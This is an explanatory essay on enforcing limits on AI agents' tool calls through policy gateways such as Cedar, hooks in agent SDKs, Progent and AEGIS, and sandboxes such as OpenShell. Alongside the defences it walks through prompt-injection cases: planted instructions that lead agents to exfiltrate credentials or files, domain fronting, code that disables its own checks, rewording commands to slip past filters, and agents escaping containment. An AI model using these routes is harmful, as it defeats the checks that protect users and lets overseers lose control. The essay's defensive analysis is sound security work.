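Validation checks that a rule makes sense for the tools, but it doesn't show what the rule allows. AWS released a set of programs called Cedar Analysis for that purpose. They translate rules into a formula whose variables stand for the parts of a request, then pass it to an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that make the formula true or proves that none exist.

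AWS gives examples of the mistakes this can reveal. One rule permits refunds for customers whose tier is both Gold and Platinum. The author meant "or", and the solver proves that no request can satisfy the rule. Another permits bulk discounts when the quantity is at least 100 or below 100, which covers every order. In a third example, one rule permits refunds under $100 for Gold customers, while another forbids refunds under $500 for Gold and Platinum customers. Each is sensible alone, but the second leaves the first with no effect.

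A team can set AWS's gateway to refuse a new rule if the analysis reports any problem. AWS's *Policy create and update* explains that the check covers the new rule together with all existing ones, which matters for conflicts like the one in the last example.

The analysis can also compare two versions of a set of rules. In AWS's example, an online shop gives a discount on orders of at least 50 items, except on limited-edition products. An employee edits the exception so that it applies only to limited-edition orders of more than 200. Adding a condition looks like tightening the rule. But the condition is inside an exception, so it has the opposite effect. Let *q* be the quantity and *L* mean that the order contains a limited-edition product:

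```
old:              q ≥ 50  and  not L
new:              q ≥ 50  and  not (L and q > 200)

new but not old:  L  and  50 ≤ q ≤ 200
old but not new:  impossible
```

If a customer orders 73 limited-edition items, the old rule refuses the discount because *L* is true. The new rule grants it because 73 is not above 200, so the exception does not apply. Since the new rule allows every request the old one did and some others, Cedar Analysis labels the edit "more permissive". The other possible labels are "less permissive", "equivalent" and "incomparable", which means that each version allows something the other refuses.

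Tidying rules can also make them stricter by accident. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* splits one rule for a photo-sharing site into three simpler ones, one of which forbids access to private photos. The new rules look equivalent to the original, but the forbid rule also locks owners out of their own private photos. Cedar Analysis compares the two versions and reports that the new one is less permissive. Replacing the forbid rule with an exception restores the original meaning.

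These reports are useful only if people can rely on them. Cedar's analysis is sound, so when it finds no bad request, none exists. It is also complete, so every problem it reports corresponds to a request that could really occur. Group membership made this hard. In Cedar, teams can belong to other teams, and a naive translation lets the solver consider impossible cases where team A belongs to team B and B belongs to A. Ruling this out for all teams requires formulas that a solver may never finish checking. Cutler and colleagues noticed that a rule without loops can refer to only a limited number of entities, so they rule out circular membership only among those. In their tests, translating and solving took 75 milliseconds on average. They proved the method correct on paper in 2024, and by June 2025 AWS had published proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

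### Cedar, Rego and CEL

Cedar's competitors are older and have wider uses. Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, an open-source engine that companies use for many kinds of rules, including checks on cloud infrastructure. Rego descends from Datalog, a language for querying facts. CEL, the Common Expression Language, began at Google and is used to evaluate single expressions inside a larger program. Both agentgateway and Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines, use CEL.

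| | Cedar | Rego | CEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a rule can use | Attributes and group membership of one request; wildcards in text | Searches through structured data; regular expressions; custom logic | Values from the host program; tests over lists; regular expressions |
| Meaning of allow and deny | Fixed by the language | Chosen by the rule's author | Chosen by the host program |
| Does evaluation end? | Yes, in quadratic time at worst | Yes, but in exponential time at worst | Yes, though nested tests over lists can be slow |
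| Exact comparison of two rule sets | Yes | No general method | No comparable analyser comes with the language |

Rego's flexibility is useful when a rule has to search a company's own data or combine verdicts in an unusual way, but it also requires readers to first work out what "deny" means in each set of rules. Open Policy Agent's *rego_recursion_error* explains that Rego bans recursion and `while` loops to guarantee that evaluation ends, so termination alone is no reason to prefer Cedar.

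Exact analysis is a better reason. An analyser for Rego would be difficult because Rego has negation, and comparing queries that combine negation with searches over data is undecidable even without recursion. Cutler and colleagues reach the same conclusion from a theorem that no algorithm can decide in general whether two Datalog programs are equivalent, but that theorem concerns programs with recursion, which Rego forbids.

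Speed is a weaker argument. Cutler and colleagues found Cedar between 43 and 81 times faster than Rego on three example applications. All three depend on nested groups, which Cedar handles natively and Rego has to compute, and the paper acknowledges that working out membership beforehand speeds Rego up a great deal. In the document-sharing example, Rego's median time at the largest size was 676 microseconds, against 5 for Cedar. That difference is negligible for an agent that waits seconds for its model.

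Any of these languages would work for a limit on refunds. Cedar is the best of the three when many people edit many rules and somebody has to know what each edit changed. A company that already runs Open Policy Agent may reasonably prefer to use a single language for everything. Cedar also doesn't require a gateway. Strands Agents' *Cedar Authorization* describes how to evaluate Cedar rules inside an agent built with the Strands SDK.

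### From a file to enforcement

Because the rules are text, a team can treat a change to a limit like any other software change. The team keeps the refund rule in a file such as `refund_policy.cedar` under version control, where a colleague reviews each edit and the history records who made it. Before deployment, automated tests send sample requests to the engine and check its verdicts against the expected ones. For the shop, the samples should include refunds of $300, $500, $501 and $700, a request without an amount, and one for minus $700. The rule above would wrongly allow the last one, since −700 is also at most 500. Adding the condition `context.input.amount > 0` would fix this.

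Tests cover only the requests somebody thought of, so the next step is to try the rule on live traffic. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes a setting for individual rules that makes the gateway evaluate a rule on every call but leave it out of the verdict. The gateway counts how often the rule matched and how often it would have changed the result. If a new forbid rule would have changed nothing over several weeks, enforcing it should not disrupt current work. The count gives no evidence about whether the rule would stop an attack, unless one happened during those weeks.

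The count can also mislead a team that wants to lower a limit. Suppose the shop plans to reduce its maximum refund from $500 to $300 and adds a log-only permit for refunds up to $300. The count stays at zero even if customers receive many $400 refunds, because the old permit still allows them and adding a permit can never turn an approval into a refusal. The shop should instead test a forbid on refunds above $300.

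When the results look right, the team switches the rule to active, and can switch it back without deleting it. Changes take effect within a few seconds, so some refunds may still get through after the team adds an emergency rule to forbid them. If the whole policy engine is in log-only mode, even an active rule blocks nothing until the team turns on enforcement for the engine.

A team can block every tool call on a new gateway and then permit tools one at a time. A rule that names a particular gateway needs that gateway's identifier, so the team has to create the gateway before it can add the rule. If the team attaches an enforcing policy engine before adding any rules, the engine refuses every call because it has no permits.

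### A consistent rule can still be wrong

The main objection is that Cedar Analysis proves facts about the rules as written, and an organization can write the wrong rules. For example, AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* states a requirement that refunds be "limited to $500 or less", but its rule uses the condition `amount < 500`. Like Brooker's rule, it refuses a refund of exactly $500. The analysis reports nothing because the rule can be satisfied, does not permit everything and conflicts with no other rule.

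A mistake about units could be much more expensive. If the payment tool expects whole cents, the shop's condition `amount <= 500` limits refunds to $5. If the shop corrects the limit to 50000 and the tool later changes to dollars, the rule permits refunds of up to $50,000. Both versions of the rule pass validation because the schema specifies that the amount is an integer but doesn't specify its unit.

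Comparing a policy with an older version also can't show whether an edit is right. The shop may have wanted to offer discounts on 73 limited-edition items, in which case the new policy is more permissive by design. But the report narrows the question from whether the edit is safe to whether orders of 50 to 200 limited-edition items should get a discount, which a sales manager who has never read a Cedar rule can answer.

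Defenders can reply that a team can also write down its intentions and have the solver check the rules against them. The shop could check whether the rules permit any refund over $500, and the answer would cover every possible call. This works well for a few broad prohibitions that stay the same while the detailed rules change. It works less well when the same person writes the rule and the check, since an author who reads "$500 or less" as "less than $500" will probably make the same mistake in both.

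## The case for checks inside the agent's own software

A gateway evaluates a tool call using its arguments and a token. The harness also has access to the customer's original message, every earlier tool result, and local tool calls that never reach a gateway. Advocates of checks in the harness argue that the safety of a call often depends on this context. Microsoft gives the example of an agent with a token for Slack, the workplace chat service. The agent can safely use the token to post a meeting summary until it has read a confidential document or added outsiders to the group. An access rule based only on the credential and the tool gives the same result before and after, because neither has changed.

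*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) points out that whether a tool call should be allowed can also depend on the user's task. An agent asked to email Alice an update should call the email tool, but if the user asked only for a summary of unread messages, a call to the same tool may come from an instruction that somebody planted in one of them. A fixed rule for the email tool would be too strict for the first task or too loose for the second.

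A check in the harness also avoids a trip across a network. Microsoft reports that its own toolkit evaluates typical rule sets in less than a millisecond per call. Like Cedar's speed advantage, the time saved is negligible compared with the model's response time, so the main reasons for checking in the harness are context and local tools.

### Hooks, wrappers and middleware

In simplified Python, a hook that enforces the shop's limit could look like this:

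```python
def before_tool(call, session):
    if call.name == "issue_refund" and call.amount > 500:
        return deny("Refunds above $500 need a supervisor.")
    return no_opinion()
```

A wrapper takes the place of the tool. It checks the arguments and then calls the original function, so the harness needs no special support for it:

```python
def guarded_refund(order, account, amount):
    if amount > 500:
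        return "Refused: refunds above $500 need a supervisor."
    return issue_refund(order, account, amount)

tools["issue_refund"] = guarded_refund
```

Middleware surrounds the call. It receives the call together with a function, often named `next`, that continues to the tool, so the same code can act before and after:

```python
def middleware(call, session, next):
    if call.name == "issue_refund":
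        if session.refunded + call.amount > 1000:
            return "Refused: this would exceed $1,000 for the session."
        session.refunded += call.amount
    result = next(call)
    return remove_card_numbers(result)
```

The last line changes the result before the model reads it. The lines above it stop the third of the five $400 refunds. The code adds each amount to the total before paying, because a model can request several refunds at once, and they might otherwise all be checked against the old total and pass. A real version would subtract the amount if the payment failed and keep the total in a database so that it survives a restart.

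The harness also has an advantage with the shell script if both are on the same machine. A hook can open `weekly_report.sh` and compare it with an approved copy, whereas a gateway may receive only the command. The comparison catches an edited script, provided the file doesn't change between the check and the run. It doesn't help with a script that the agent has just written, because there is no approved copy to compare it with.

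### What three SDKs provide

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft each build their SDK around a different one of these patterns.

| | Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK | OpenAI's Agents SDK | Microsoft's Agent Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern | Hooks, filtered by tool name | Guardrails that wrap individual function tools | Middleware around function calls |
| Options before the call | Allow, deny, ask a person or defer; rewrite the arguments | Allow, reject with a message or stop the run | Continue to the tool or not; end the loop |
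| Options after the call | Replace the output or add a note | Replace the output with a message or stop the run | Change the returned value |

In Anthropic's SDK, several hooks can check the same call in parallel, and the strictest decision applies. If a hook times out, the SDK blocks the call. But if a hook crashes, the call continues to the normal permission checks unless the developer has set `onFailure` to `"block"`, an option Anthropic added in a recent version. A shop that relies on a hook to enforce its refund limit should use this option.

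Hooks that apply only to named tools can also miss other ways to do the same thing. Anthropic's documentation includes a hook that stops the Write and Edit tools from changing `.env` files, where developers often keep passwords. It does nothing if the model changes the file with a shell command. On Windows it doesn't even stop the Write tool, because it looks for a forward slash in the path.

OpenAI's tool guardrails have a narrower reach. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, they do not apply to tools that OpenAI hosts or to the SDK's built-in tools that run shell commands, control a computer and patch files. A guardrail could therefore enforce the shop's refund limit but could not inspect the shell command. The SDK also has guardrails for the user's input, but by default these run alongside the model, so a tool may already have acted by the time one of them detects a problem. OpenAI's *Guardrails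 and human review* advises developers to put validation next to the tool that causes the side effect.

Microsoft's middleware can set a `Terminate` flag, which ends the loop without sending the function's result back to the model. Microsoft warns that this may also cancel other functions the model requested in the same step.

### Progent: rules for one task

The shop's $500 limit is the same for every customer. Progent can add rules that apply only to the current task. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments, and can set out what happens in place of a blocked call. For a customer who wants a refund on order A-1042, the policy might be as follows, in slightly simplified notation:

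```
forbid issue_refund  when { not (amount <= 500) },
       fallback "Refunds above $500 need a supervisor."
allow  issue_refund  when { order = "A-1042" and account = "C-318" }
allow  look_up_order when { order = "A-1042" }
```

In Progent, as in Cedar, a forbid rule overrides any allow rule, and a call that matches neither is blocked. Progent's conditions can also use regular expressions. A language model can write the rules for a task, since nobody could write a policy by hand for every possible request.

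The model drafts the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read any outside text. After each tool call, it decides whether a call of that kind could justify a change, without reading the result. Only if the answer is yes does it read the result and propose a new policy. An injected instruction could influence that proposal, so an SMT solver compares the old policy with the new one. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that policy *P* allows:

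```
A(new) ⊆ A(old)     apply the change automatically
otherwise           treat it as an expansion and require approval
```

Suppose the order lookup shows that the item cost $300. Lowering the refund limit to $300 only removes permissions, so Progent applies the change. If a planted sentence in the order causes the model to try to add account X-999, the solver finds a call that the new policy allows and the old one doesn't, and Progent holds the change for approval. The set of permitted calls can therefore only shrink between approvals, a property Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

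In tests on AgentDojo, Progent used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, as both the agent and the policy writer. Without a defence, 39.9% of attacks succeeded. A policy that the model generated from the request and never updated reduced this to 2.5%. The main configuration combined generated rules with a few hand-written ones that allowed harmless read-only tools, and 1.0% of attacks succeeded. The agent still completed about as many ordinary tasks as it did without a defence. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion of it, no attack succeeded.

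The paper gives no AgentDojo result for rules written entirely by hand. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, generated policies reduced attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%, and hand-written ones reduced it to zero. Most of the attacks that succeeded against the generated policies involved tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. A person who knows which tools to trust can exclude the attack tools.

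The experiment behind the 1.0% figure approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user, so the solver blocked nothing and the figure is not evidence for monotonic confinement. The low rate shows that GPT-4o wrote narrow policies and that the injected text seldom led it to loosen them. Even text that told the policy writer to permit the attacker's tools raised the attack success rate only slightly. The guarantee matters when somebody refuses expansions, and the paper got the zero rate by assuming reviewers with strong security awareness. Only 6% of updates needed approval, so a reviewer would at least have time to read them.

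*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's updates may loosen the rules when a tool result contains an injection. An operator can prevent this by denying all expansions, but some tasks would fail, including Progent's own running example. In that example, the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email, and the first policy can't include the tools the list requires because nobody has opened the email yet.

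Progent also fits the shop less well because it assumes that the user is honest, while the shop's user is a customer, who may be the attacker. A model that writes a policy for "refund me $700" may well allow $700. The $500 limit therefore has to be a generic policy, Progent's term for hand-written rules that stay fixed and take priority over generated ones. The shop should also write it as a forbid, as above, because if a generic rule allowed all refunds up to $500, Progent would follow it without checking the stricter rule for order A-1042.

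*AgentSpec* (2025) describes a simpler language in which each rule has a triggering event, conditions and an enforcement action. At the shop, a refund could trigger a rule that asks a person for confirmation if the amount is above $500. A rule can also make the agent examine its own conduct, but this leaves the decision to a model that an attacker may be influencing. The language also has versions for robots, self-driving vehicles and agents that run code.

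### One check for fourteen frameworks

A team that uses several SDKs would have to build separate hooks for each. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) presents a system that supports 14 agent frameworks in Python, JavaScript and Go. In Python, a developer adds two lines. The second, `agentguard.auto()`, replaces functions in the installed model libraries while the program runs. When a model's response contains a tool call, the replacement code pauses the agent and sends the call to a separate service for a decision.

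The service first extracts all text from the call's arguments, including text nested up to 32 levels deep. It then compares the text with 22 patterns for known dangers, such as database injection and attempts to read password files. Finally, it checks the call against policies written in JSON Schema, a format for describing valid data. The service can allow the call, block it, or hold it for up to five minutes while a person decides.

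AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in a suite that its developers assembled. It also flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%, and added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds in a local installation.

The 48 attacks show that the patterns work on the kinds of attack they were written for. They are little evidence of how the patterns would perform against attackers who study and avoid them, and the paper acknowledges that new variants may get through. Even if the 48 had been a random sample of real attacks, a perfect score would be compatible with a miss rate of about 6%. Only two of the 48 tried to send data outside, far too few to judge how AEGIS would handle the shop's customer file. Neither the command `sh weekly_report.sh` nor a $700 refund contains anything for the patterns to match, though a schema with a maximum of 500 would stop the refund.

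All six false positives were legitimate database queries flagged because they contained the word OR, which also appears in a common form of injection. An agent that rarely queries a database might never trigger this error, while one that analyses sales all day could trigger it constantly. If every call had an independent 1.2% chance of a false alarm, an agent that makes 50 calls per task would run into at least one in nearly half its tasks.

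### Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, introduced in April 2026, checks tools at more stages. Before the model reads a tool's description, the toolkit scans it for hidden instructions. It also stores a fingerprint of the description so that it can detect whether the tool's owner later changes it. Microsoft's tutorial *MCP Security Gateway* lists the checks on each call in order: a list of forbidden tools, a list of permitted ones, a search of the arguments for dangerous patterns, a limit on the number of calls, and a person's approval if the tool requires it. If an unexpected error occurs during these checks, the toolkit refuses the call. The toolkit also scans the tool's response, which it can block, redact or merely log.

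Some defaults are looser than this suggests. Microsoft's draft specification, *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), treats an empty list of permitted tools as permitting every tool. The tutorial's opening example scans a tool described as executing arbitrary shell commands and reports no threats, because the scanner searches for deceptive descriptions and this one is accurate. Other defaults may be too strict. The built-in patterns reject any argument with text between backticks, which a shell can run as a command but which is harmless in a customer's note.

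As of April 2026 the toolkit judged each call separately, so it could limit the number of refunds but not their total. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, a newer module of the toolkit, provides a way around this. It defines eight points at which an agent's program can request a verdict, from start-up to shutdown, and at each one the program supplies a snapshot of whatever the policy needs. For the third $400 refund, the policy's input could include:

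```json
{
  "intervention_point": "pre_tool_call",
  "policy_target": {
    "kind": "tool_args",
    "value": { "account": "C-318", "amount": 400 }
  },
  "snapshot": { "refunded_this_session": 800 }
}
```

A Rego rule can add the two amounts and deny the refund. But the specification leaves the record-keeping to the harness, and if the harness omits the earlier refunds, the rule cannot include them in the total.

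### What to tell an agent after a refusal

After a refusal without a reason, like the default denial from AWS's gateway, the model may waste several attempts finding out what was wrong. Microsoft's toolkit returns a reason with each verdict, for example that a tool is on the deny list. The model can then stop trying that tool, but the message doesn't include an alternative. Progent's default message gives the reason, suggests other tools or arguments, and repeats the user's original request. Repeating the request may also help an agent return to its task after an injected instruction has diverted it. Shi and colleagues did not compare messages with and without reasons, so their results don't show how much the explanation helps.

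A useful reason can also help an attacker. When Microsoft's toolkit rejects a database command that deletes a table, its message includes the exact pattern the command matched. A model under an attacker's influence could reword the command to avoid that pattern and still delete the table. Revealing the shop's $500 limit carries less risk.

The model may still split the $700 refund into two of $350, however the message is worded. Preventing that requires a rule that limits the total refunded for each order.

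Sometimes a blocked tool call should end the agent's run. OpenAI's Guardrails library by default lets the agent carry on and explain the problem to the user, but OpenAI also provides a setting that halts the run. Continuing makes sense when the agent tried to issue too large a refund. Halting is safer when it tried to upload a customer file, because it may be following an attacker's instructions and could try another way to send the file.

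### Code that can remove its own check

Checks in the harness have a serious weakness: other code in the same process can switch them off. One line undoes the wrapper shown earlier:

```python
tools["issue_refund"] = issue_refund
```

The model could do this only with a tool that runs code inside the harness's process. Some agents have such a tool because they act by writing Python. A malicious package that the application imports could do it too. AEGIS works by replacing functions in a running program, and other code in that program could put the originals back. Such a check fails Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be tamper-proof.

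A shell command normally runs in a separate process and cannot rewrite the harness's memory this way. But if the command can read the payment key, it can contact the payment service directly, without a tool call for the hook to check. Yuan and colleagues exclude calls made outside the software they instrument, although their paper's subtitle is "No Tool Call Left Unchecked".

The other weakness is repetition. Microsoft complains that a company using hooks must rewrite the same policy for every framework it uses, and that its security team has no single place to inspect the rules. Under Microsoft's specification, programs in Python and Node.js can load the same policy file and reach the same verdict. Each program must still request that verdict before acting, so if a team forgets to add the request, the program's actions go unchecked.

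Moving the decision into a separate process addresses part of this problem. AEGIS does so, and OpenAI recommends that agents doing cybersecurity work use a separate policy component that receives only the proposed action and the context needed to judge it. Code in the harness then can't rewrite the rules or erase the log, and several applications can share one set of rules. The separate process adds a few milliseconds per call. But the harness still controls whether a call is sent for a decision, so compromised code inside it can pay the refund without a check.

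To close that gap, the separate process has to hold the payment key and make the payment itself, which makes it a gateway. The harness can still send it the context that made the harness an attractive place for checks. But a compromised harness could send false context, such as a report that it has refunded nothing so far, so the gateway should count the refunds itself.

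## The case for sandboxing

Once a shell command starts another program, the harness no longer controls what that program does, and a gateway may never receive its traffic. Advocates of sandboxing therefore restrict the running code instead of examining the request that starts it. To read a file, start a process or open a network connection, a program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The shop's `weekly_report.sh` could upload the customer file with the `curl` command, with a Python library or with a program that the agent had just written. All three methods need a network connection, so a sandbox without network access blocks them all.

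A February 2026 test inside Anthropic supports this argument. A researcher tricked a colleague into pasting a prompt into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt told the agent to read the employee's AWS credentials, encode them and send them to an outside address. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the agent did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Checks that compare an action with the user's wishes could not detect the attack, because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic would have stopped it. The test repeated one prompt 25 times, so the 96% success rate is weak evidence about other attacks, but the reasoning applies to any attack that arrives through a trusted user.

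### From files to the network

A file restriction limits which paths a program can read or change. On Linux, a kernel feature called Landlock lets a process give up access to everything outside a list of directories. Every program it starts inherits the restriction, and none can lift it. The shop could let the report script read sales totals but not the customer file. It would have to trust the kernel and its own list of paths. Links are a common problem because a link inside a permitted folder can point to a file outside it, so Anthropic advises finding a file's real location before checking its path.

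System-call filters limit what a program can request from the kernel. Linux's filter, seccomp, can refuse, for example, calls that load kernel modules or trace other processes. It can examine a call's number and simple arguments but not the text of a file path, so it complements file restrictions but can't replace them. Allowed calls still go to the same kernel, and a flaw in the code that handles any of them could let the program escape the sandbox.

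A container gives a group of programs their own view of the files, processes and network interfaces. Code in one container normally can't find or stop another customer's processes. But all containers on a machine share its kernel, which has millions of lines of code, far too many to meet Anderson's requirement that a checker be small enough to verify. gVisor, which Anthropic uses when Claude runs code on the claude.ai website, puts a second, smaller kernel between the container and the host. This kernel handles most system calls itself and passes only a restricted set to the host. The operator then relies mainly on gVisor and that narrower set of calls.

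A virtual machine has its own complete kernel. Lightweight versions imitate only a few hardware devices, so they start faster and give an attacker less code to exploit. Code that takes over the guest kernel still has to defeat the hypervisor, the software that divides the physical machine between guests, to reach the host. The operator has to trust the hypervisor and whatever the guest shares with the host. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine with access to a folder the user selects, so an attacker who controlled the guest could still ruin everything in that folder.

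These layers don't control which outside servers the code may contact, so the sandbox also removes every direct route to the network. It leaves only a connection to an egress proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards traffic only to destinations on an approved list. The operator has to trust the proxy, the list and every service on it.

### The sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code runs on a developer's own computer and sandboxes commands with operating system tools. It uses Seatbelt on macOS and, on Linux, bubblewrap, which builds container-like environments. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, commands can by default write only in the current project but can read most of the computer. Unless somebody denies access, they can therefore read a customer file elsewhere on the disk, and the network restriction has to stop them from sending it out.

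A proxy outside the sandbox checks each requested hostname against a list. If the host isn't listed, the user gets a prompt, and an employee who believes a planted task is legitimate may well approve it. Administrators can make the proxy refuse unlisted hosts automatically. The standard proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, so it can't detect domain fronting, in which a program opens an encrypted connection under an approved hostname and then names a different host inside it. If both sites use the same content delivery network, the data can reach the hidden one. Preventing this requires a proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic.

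By default, if the sandbox can't start, perhaps because bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the model can also request to run it outside, subject to the normal permission checks. Administrators can turn off both defaults, and a shop that relies on the sandbox to protect customer files should.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, starts with the network off and can write only to the active workspace. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the `.git` and `.codex` directories are read-only even there. Such directories can contain settings or scripts that another program later runs outside the sandbox. Anthropic had a related problem between mid-2025 and January 2026. A downloaded project could define a hook in its Claude Code settings, and the hook ran before the user agreed to trust the project. Claude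 Code now reads those settings only after the user agrees.

Codex has separate settings for network access and its filtering proxy, which are easy to misread. Turning on the proxy doesn't grant network access, but granting access without the proxy gives commands an unrestricted connection. With both on, the proxy allows only listed destinations. It also looks up each hostname and refuses any that resolve to a private address, such as that of an internal database. A hostile name server could return a harmless address during this check and a private one afterwards, so OpenAI recommends a further control at a lower network layer if that is a concern.

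OpenAI's cloud version runs setup and the agent's work in separate phases. The setup phase has network access to install software and can use configured secrets. The system removes those secrets before the agent starts, so the agent can't leak them whatever the model does. By default, the agent also works offline.

### Fewer approval prompts

Both companies also promote sandboxes as a way to interrupt people less, since users who face constant prompts stop reading them. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use. OpenAI's *Sandbox* makes the same argument for Codex without giving a figure.

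The 84% drop measures convenience more than safety. It results partly from the sandbox's automatic mode, in which Claude Code approves sandboxed commands without asking. The figure also comes from the company's own staff. An agent that mostly uses connectors would benefit less, because Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Its built-in file tools, MCP tools and screen control depend on other permissions.

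### NVIDIA's OpenShell

OpenShell, an open-source runtime from the chipmaker NVIDIA, puts the whole agent, including its harness, inside the sandbox. Claude Code and Codex can run in it unmodified. NVIDIA argues that if an agent has full access and its guardrails run in its own process, it is policing itself. The company compares OpenShell to a browser tab, which isolates a web page without trusting its code. *NVIDIA OpenShell pone límites reales a los agentes de IA* (Blanco, 2026) reports that version 0.1.0 came out on 28 September 2026.

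NVIDIA (2026) describes a reference design with four parts. The sandbox isolates the agent. A supervisor outside the sandbox checks outgoing requests and controls access to credentials. A component NVIDIA calls the gateway creates sandboxes and distributes their policies, so it differs from the tool gateways described earlier. A policy prover checks that a policy grants no more than the organisation's maximum permissions, much as Progent's solver checks whether a new policy expands an old one.

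OpenShell uses Landlock to restrict file access and seccomp to restrict system calls, and it locks both sets of rules when it creates the sandbox. But a team can change network rules while the agent runs. An agent that runs into a restriction can propose a change, which a person approves or rejects.

The network rules are more detailed than a list of hostnames. NVIDIA's *What is the best way to control which external APIs* (2026) explains that a rule names the destination and the programs that may contact it, and can also specify the HTTP method and path. For the shop, a rule could look roughly like this:

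```yaml
network_policies:
  payments:
    endpoints:
      - host: payments.shop.example
        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        rules:
          - allow: { method: POST, path: /refunds }
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/local/bin/refund-client
```

The refund client can create a refund but can't delete an account through the same service, because deletion would need a method or path that the rule doesn't allow. Naming the program in the rule is useful only if the program does one job. If the rule named the Python interpreter instead, any Python script the agent wrote could send refunds.

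NVIDIA told CBS News that OpenShell could have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and that more than 100 organisations use it (*Nvidia says its new OpenShell platform can stop AI agents from*). A network that refuses unknown destinations would block a direct connection to Hugging Face, but the agents could still have reached it if they had another route, such as an approved service that could forward their traffic. NVIDIA (2026) itself attributes recent breakouts to agents that escaped environments meant to contain them, so calling an environment isolated is little evidence that it will contain an agent.

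To guard against a compromised host, NVIDIA places a second check in separate hardware. Its Sentry software runs on a network processor that sits on the machine's only path to the model. NVIDIA says Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds of detecting a violation. Software that took over the main processor would still have to get past the network processor, but the shop would need NVIDIA's equipment to use Sentry.

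### An approved address can still receive a stolen file

A list of approved hosts can permit more than its author realises. Claude Cowork has to contact `api.anthropic.com` to reach its model. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could give the agent hidden instructions and an attacker's key for the same service. The agent read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's account. Every layer of isolation worked as designed, and the proxy forwarded the data because the destination was on the list.

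Anthropic now assumes that approving a domain gives access to every function the domain offers. It added a proxy inside the virtual machine that decrypts requests to Anthropic's service and passes only those with the session token issued to that machine, so requests with the attacker's key fail. The check belongs in the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't otherwise distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's.

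The shop could suffer the same attack if its payment provider lets customers upload documents. An attacker with an account at that provider could plant a key and receive the customer file at an approved address. OpenShell's restriction to one path would help, unless the refund request had a free-text field large enough to carry the data.

The case also shows that the custom-built parts of a sandbox deserve the closest review. Anthropic reports that the hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp held up, but the proxy it wrote itself failed. A new proxy has been tested only by its developers, not by the years of attacks on other systems that established components have survived.

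### What sandboxes and gateways can tell apart

The OpenShell rule above would allow both of these requests:

```http
POST /refunds                     POST /refunds
Host: payments.shop.example       Host: payments.shop.example

{ "amount": 300 }                 { "amount": 700 }
```

The program, destination, method and path are identical. Only the body differs, and the rule doesn't check the amount. A proxy that filters only by hostname checks even less of the request. If the refund goes through a connector outside Claude Code's sandbox, the sandbox doesn't handle the request.

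A gateway has the opposite strengths, because it receives the amount but not the contents of the script.

| Test action | Sandbox with a list of approved hosts | Gateway |
|---|---|---|
| $700 refund | Allows it, like a $300 refund | Refuses it |
| Five $400 refunds | Allows all five | Stops the third if it keeps a running total |
| Script that uploads a customer file | Blocks the upload | Allows the script if the shell tool is permitted |

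A team could narrow the difference by making the egress proxy decrypt each request, read the amount and count earlier refunds. The proxy would then need the payment service's schema and the shop's business rules, and would act as a gateway at the edge of the sandbox.

### Coarse rules and blocked work

Critics can fairly object that a sandbox is too coarse for most of what a business wants to control. Refund limits, discounts for particular customers and rules about who may approve an expense all depend on what a request means, which the kernel doesn't process.

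Sandboxes also obstruct legitimate work. Docker, which developers use to run containers, doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, so Anthropic suggests running Docker commands outside it, where the sandbox's limits don't apply. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because every new capability needs configuration. Overly strict isolation can also hide problems from security teams. Companies that tried Cowork found that their security software couldn't inspect its virtual machine. Anthropic lets them retrieve event logs afterwards, but these don't replace live monitoring.

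Designers may also have to trade some isolation for reliability. Cowork's first version ran the agent loop inside the virtual machine, so no component outside could let a command escape. But if the machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working. Anthropic therefore moved the loop outside and kept code execution inside. It considers the loss of security minimal because the machine still restricts the code. The move would matter more for the shop if the loop also held the payment key.

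Defenders of sandboxing can accept that business rules belong in a gateway, because the gateway still needs a closed network to enforce them, and Brooker's box provides one. If the gateway also holds the only payment key, a script can't pay a refund without passing the $500 check. Tigera's *NVIDIA OpenShell Secures the Agent. Who Governs the Fleet?* similarly proposes pairing OpenShell with the gateway that Tigera sells.

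The reply holds only if the sandbox contains everything that could otherwise make a payment. Blocking network access for shell commands isn't enough if the harness runs outside the sandbox with its own connection and keys. OpenShell's design suits this purpose better than a sandbox for shell commands alone, but a mistake in its network policy can stop the entire agent.

### Who supplies the sandbox

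A finished product such as Codex comes with a sandbox, but a developer who builds an agent on a provider's API may have to supply one. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared four providers using documentation saved on 22 May 2026. Only OpenAI offered a general sandbox, with files, a shell and installed packages, in its Agents SDK. Anthropic defined its shell and computer-control tools but, apart from a reference example, left the customer to supply the isolated environment. Ansari grouped Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI with Anthropic.

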